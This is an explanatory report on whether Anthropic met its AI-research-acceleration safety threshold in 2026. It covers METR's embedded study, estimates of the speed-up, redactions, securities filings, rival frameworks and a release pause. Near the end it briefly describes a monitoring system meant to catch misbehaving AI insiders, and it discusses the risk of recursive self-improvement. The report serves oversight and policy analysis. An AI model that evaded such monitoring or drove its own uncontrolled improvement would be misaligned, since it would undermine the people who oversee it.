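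A reader of the public version would have concluded that Anthropic was below its threshold. The private version supports the weaker conclusion that Anthropic was too close to the threshold to tell which side it was on. METR judged it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed it, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the models hadn't crossed it.

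Anthropic was fairly confident that something other than AI had started the acceleration in 2025, but believed that its models had since become a key reason the faster trend continued.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR published its review of the August report on 5 November, together with a much larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR did the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data.

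METR saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model, which few outsiders ever see. However, Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR had limited access to internal systems and unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It stressed that this was very uncertain, and that 1.3 or 3 times the old pace wouldn't surprise it. The main published evidence is AECI:

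| Estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| Growth in AECI since October 2025, compared with the earlier period | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Same comparison with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80% |

The interval extends from well below two to well above it. If the distribution is roughly lognormal, the chance that the true figure exceeds two is about 40%, so the estimate can't establish a doubling or rule one out. The 40% also leaves out the uncertainty about which method is best.

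METR offers two explanations for why the figure falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers. Earlier Anthropic models may have been better than their scores suggested, in which case 1.9 is probably too high. Or other companies may have tuned their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic did, in which case 1.4 is probably too low. The policy doesn't settle which figure counts, because it refers to progress in "AI aggregate capabilities" without specifying whose. If the phrase covers the whole industry, the published evidence falls well short of a doubling.

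METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It is much less sure of its 80% figure for AI's share, and it thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

Anthropic's threshold requires the pace of progress to be double both the historical pace and what the pace would be without AI. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI added 0.72 and other factors added 0.18. Without AI the pace would have been 1.18, so AI has made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If AI's share stayed at 80%, the overall pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the historical one to meet both requirements.

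This may be a stricter reading than Anthropic intends. METR's 80% is a guess, and the causes may not simply add together. The policy requires only that automation be a substantial cause of the doubling, which seems to allow for other causes. Still, a pace of "about twice" doesn't automatically meet a test with two baselines.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's study, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. It described the aim as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose the removals and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

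Anthropic's reason for withholding the details is credible. A detailed account of how one laboratory doubled its pace would help other laboratories speed up too, which would increase the danger if faster research is dangerous. Withholding the details also protects the company's trade secrets, and readers can't tell how much each motive influenced the decision.

The hidden evidence might have made METR's case look stronger. Mowshowitz reads the AECI figures as only the part of the argument that METR was allowed to make. METR is more cautious, saying that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to put it together. Readers can't examine the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, or the analysis of bottlenecks, although METR did report finding no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further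 acceleration over the next year.

METR's study also covers only well-specified tasks, on which models have improved most. It therefore can't show that AI has doubled progress in judging what to study, where Epoch AI and METR had found that the November 2026 models were still weak.

### How the November statements fit together

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. US companies do this by filing a registration statement that describes their business and its risks, and they amend it when the facts change. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred". Zinner compares the later versions and reports that Anthropic admitted on 2 November that this had already happened, adding that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and wrote on 10 November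 that it had met it.

Anthropic said this determination came from "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not from what it had observed in current models. It also removed a line saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. It didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

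In the report on Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It also did not think the model seemed close to replacing its research staff.

Cotra had already reached a different conclusion on 6 November, that the published results showed Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the study or see the hidden evidence.

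| Date | Who | What they judged | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic, Risk Report | Its pace of research up to July | Not yet doubled |
| 5 November | METR, review of that report | The models of 15 July | Plausibly crossed |
| 6 November | Cotra | The pace over the year to October | Already crossed |
| 9 November | Anthropic, report on Mythos 5.2 | One model | Not met, but uncertain |
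| 10 November | Anthropic, securities filing | Expected models and the overall pace | Met |

Anthropic's two November statements don't conflict, because a rate of progress can only be measured across a series of models. Mythos 5.2 can fall short of replacing Anthropic's researchers while its series improves fast enough to meet the pace test. The policy also lets Anthropic act on a doubling it expects, so the company can meet the threshold before any model in use does.

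Cotra and Anthropic agree that Anthropic has met the threshold but disagree about the evidence. Cotra relies on progress that has already happened, which Anthropic declined to do. Anthropic's caution is easier to defend on the published figures, because an estimate of 1.9 with an interval that starts at 1.5 doesn't establish a doubling. Anthropic has also seen the unpublished evidence, and it would have had little reason to choose the narrower wording if it agreed with Cotra.

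### Why Anthropic counts what it expects

One good reason to let expectations count is that benchmark trends lag behind research, because a model's scores arrive only after the work that produced it. Suppose a company measures progress over the previous 12 months and its pace doubles overnight. Six months later, the measured pace will be only 1.5 times the old one, and it will take a full year to reach double. A company that waited for that result would have spent the year working at a speed that its policy treats as dangerous.

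Anthropic's estimates of the speed-up rose as it added newer models. Mowshowitz says they rose from at least 1.5 times in the report on Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's study, to about 1.7 in a later report and 1.9 in METR's study. Some outside experts had expected much less, including the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

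An expectation is also much harder for anyone else to check. Forecasts for future models are among the evidence that METR couldn't describe, so readers know what Anthropic decided but can't judge whether it decided well. The filing also creates mixed incentives. A company that hides a serious risk from investors may face lawsuits, which encourages disclosure, but very rapid progress may attract investors as well as worry them. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's core business plan is to close the loop of AI improving AI, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed. Anthropic would therefore cross the threshold in its safety policy on the way to its commercial goal.

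The published evidence is weakest on the policy's last condition, that continuing the trend would probably bring even greater acceleration. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats METR's study as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had expected. He treats it as only moderate evidence on whether progress would then keep accelerating until it reached superintelligence, even with a fixed supply of chips, because a better model has to produce more research, and that extra research has to improve the next model enough.

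Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but that AI has to speed researchers up more and more just to keep progress at its new pace.

### OpenAI's and Google's equivalents

OpenAI and Google have thresholds for the same danger, but the same facts could put a company past one and well short of another.

| Threshold | What would meet it | Where a company with twice the old pace would stand |
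|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models that could replace its research staff, or a doubled pace with AI as a substantial cause | Past it, if the other conditions hold |
| OpenAI, High | Help equal to giving every researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer, compared with 2024 | Probably past it |
| OpenAI, Critical | An AI research scientist better than any human, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Well short on speed |
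| Google, automation | AI that can do all the work of any Google team improving AI, at a similar cost | Unclear, because the test is about replacement |

OpenAI's High level is equivalent to giving each researcher one good assistant, so it comes much earlier than a doubling of progress. If Cotra is even roughly right that a doubling takes a tenfold speed-up in labour, it requires far more help than that. OpenAI's Critical level, five times the normal pace of progress, is far more demanding than Anthropic's threshold. In Anthropic's ninefold example, that pace would mean a scale-up of about 59,000 times in a year.

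The consequences also differ. At OpenAI, reaching High requires only security controls, while reaching Critical halts development, as it does for biological weapons. Google's level for automation resembles Anthropic's replacement test, but AI has to replace only one team rather than the whole research staff. An early 2025 version of Google's framework also had a level for AI that substantially accelerated progress, such as by doubling the 2020–2024 rate. That level is very close to Anthropic's pace test but uses an older and probably slower baseline.

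In August 2025, OpenAI judged that GPT-5 was below its High level for self-improvement. That November, Google judged that Gemini 3 Pro was below its critical levels for AI research. Those judgments are much too old to apply to GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. METR studied only Anthropic from the inside, so its results can't show whether the other two companies have sped up as much. The lower industry-wide figure of 1.4 is weak evidence that they haven't, but it depends on public benchmark scores and would miss any progress they haven't made public.

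### The pause in releases

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay calling for a law on advanced AI with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", and control over the pace at which the most advanced AI develops. He had already argued in the autumn that companies should admit such evaluators, that democratic governments and industry should govern the pace together, and that the United States should seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls.

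Amodei considers halting AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He writes that Anthropic would stop only if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But he thinks companies need to slow down at what he calls the "most treacherous stretch of the journey".

Enforcing a speed limit on AI research would require measuring its pace, and METR's study shows how poor the present measurements are. If a law had forbidden companies to exceed twice the old pace, Anthropic might have been far below the limit or far above it, depending on which of METR's analyses a regulator used. A limit on inputs, such as the computing power a company gives to autonomous research agents, would be easier to audit. But it would share the usual weakness of rules about compute, since better agents could do more research with the same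 amount. Lorica raises the more basic difficulty of deciding what counts as AI-driven self-improvement, now that AI takes part in so much of the work.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. The pause went further than Mowshowitz had expected from the October filing, which he read as a sign that Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did.

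Pausing releases gives Anthropic time to improve its safeguards against misuse and keeps new abilities away from attackers. But the threshold describes the danger from models that a company uses internally to build better ones, and that work can continue during a pause. If Anthropic keeps training models without releasing any, outsiders will also have fewer chances to examine them. Evaluators inside the company then become more important, because they may be the only independent people who can see how its private models differ from its public ones.

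### Did the threshold require the pause?

Nothing in Anthropic's policy required it to pause releases or to propose a law. The policy's response to the threshold is a programme of work:

- Ambitious research projects on security, aimed at keeping out the best-resourced attackers.
- An "eyes on everything" system, which records all critical AI development work and uses AI to search the records for security threats, misbehaving insiders (human or AI) and suspicious training data.
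- Systematic tests of how Claude tends to behave, including examination of its inner workings.
- Better internal attacks on the company's own safeguards.
- Risk Reports on all of this, with review by at least one independent outsider.

Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't promise to follow alone, go much further. They call for a strong argument that neither a top-tier state nor any insider, including the chief executive, could use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe.

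Anthropic's two commitments to delay for a "highly capable" model depend on its competitors. The first applies only if there is clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model. That evidence would have been hard to find in November, when OpenAI's best public model scored about the same as Anthropic's on the ECI. The second applies only if there is strong evidence that competitors can contain the risk. Anthropic hasn't claimed to have either kind of evidence.

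How Anthropic met the threshold weakens even its more modest duties, because a model counts as highly capable only if the model itself crosses the threshold. In November the company concluded that its pace and its future models met the threshold but Mythos 5.2 did not. It could therefore argue that the mandatory outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report doesn't apply yet. The commitments to delay are slightly broader, because one of them covers a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop".

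Before February 2026, Anthropic could have had to stop if it crossed a threshold for AI research without adequate safeguards, but it now promises only to consider a pause.

The release pause looks like a decision of that kind. Anthropic wrote in its filing that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold, and the threshold may well have influenced its decision three weeks later. But when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, version 3.4 was still in force, and it had no rule requiring the pause or preventing the company from ending it.
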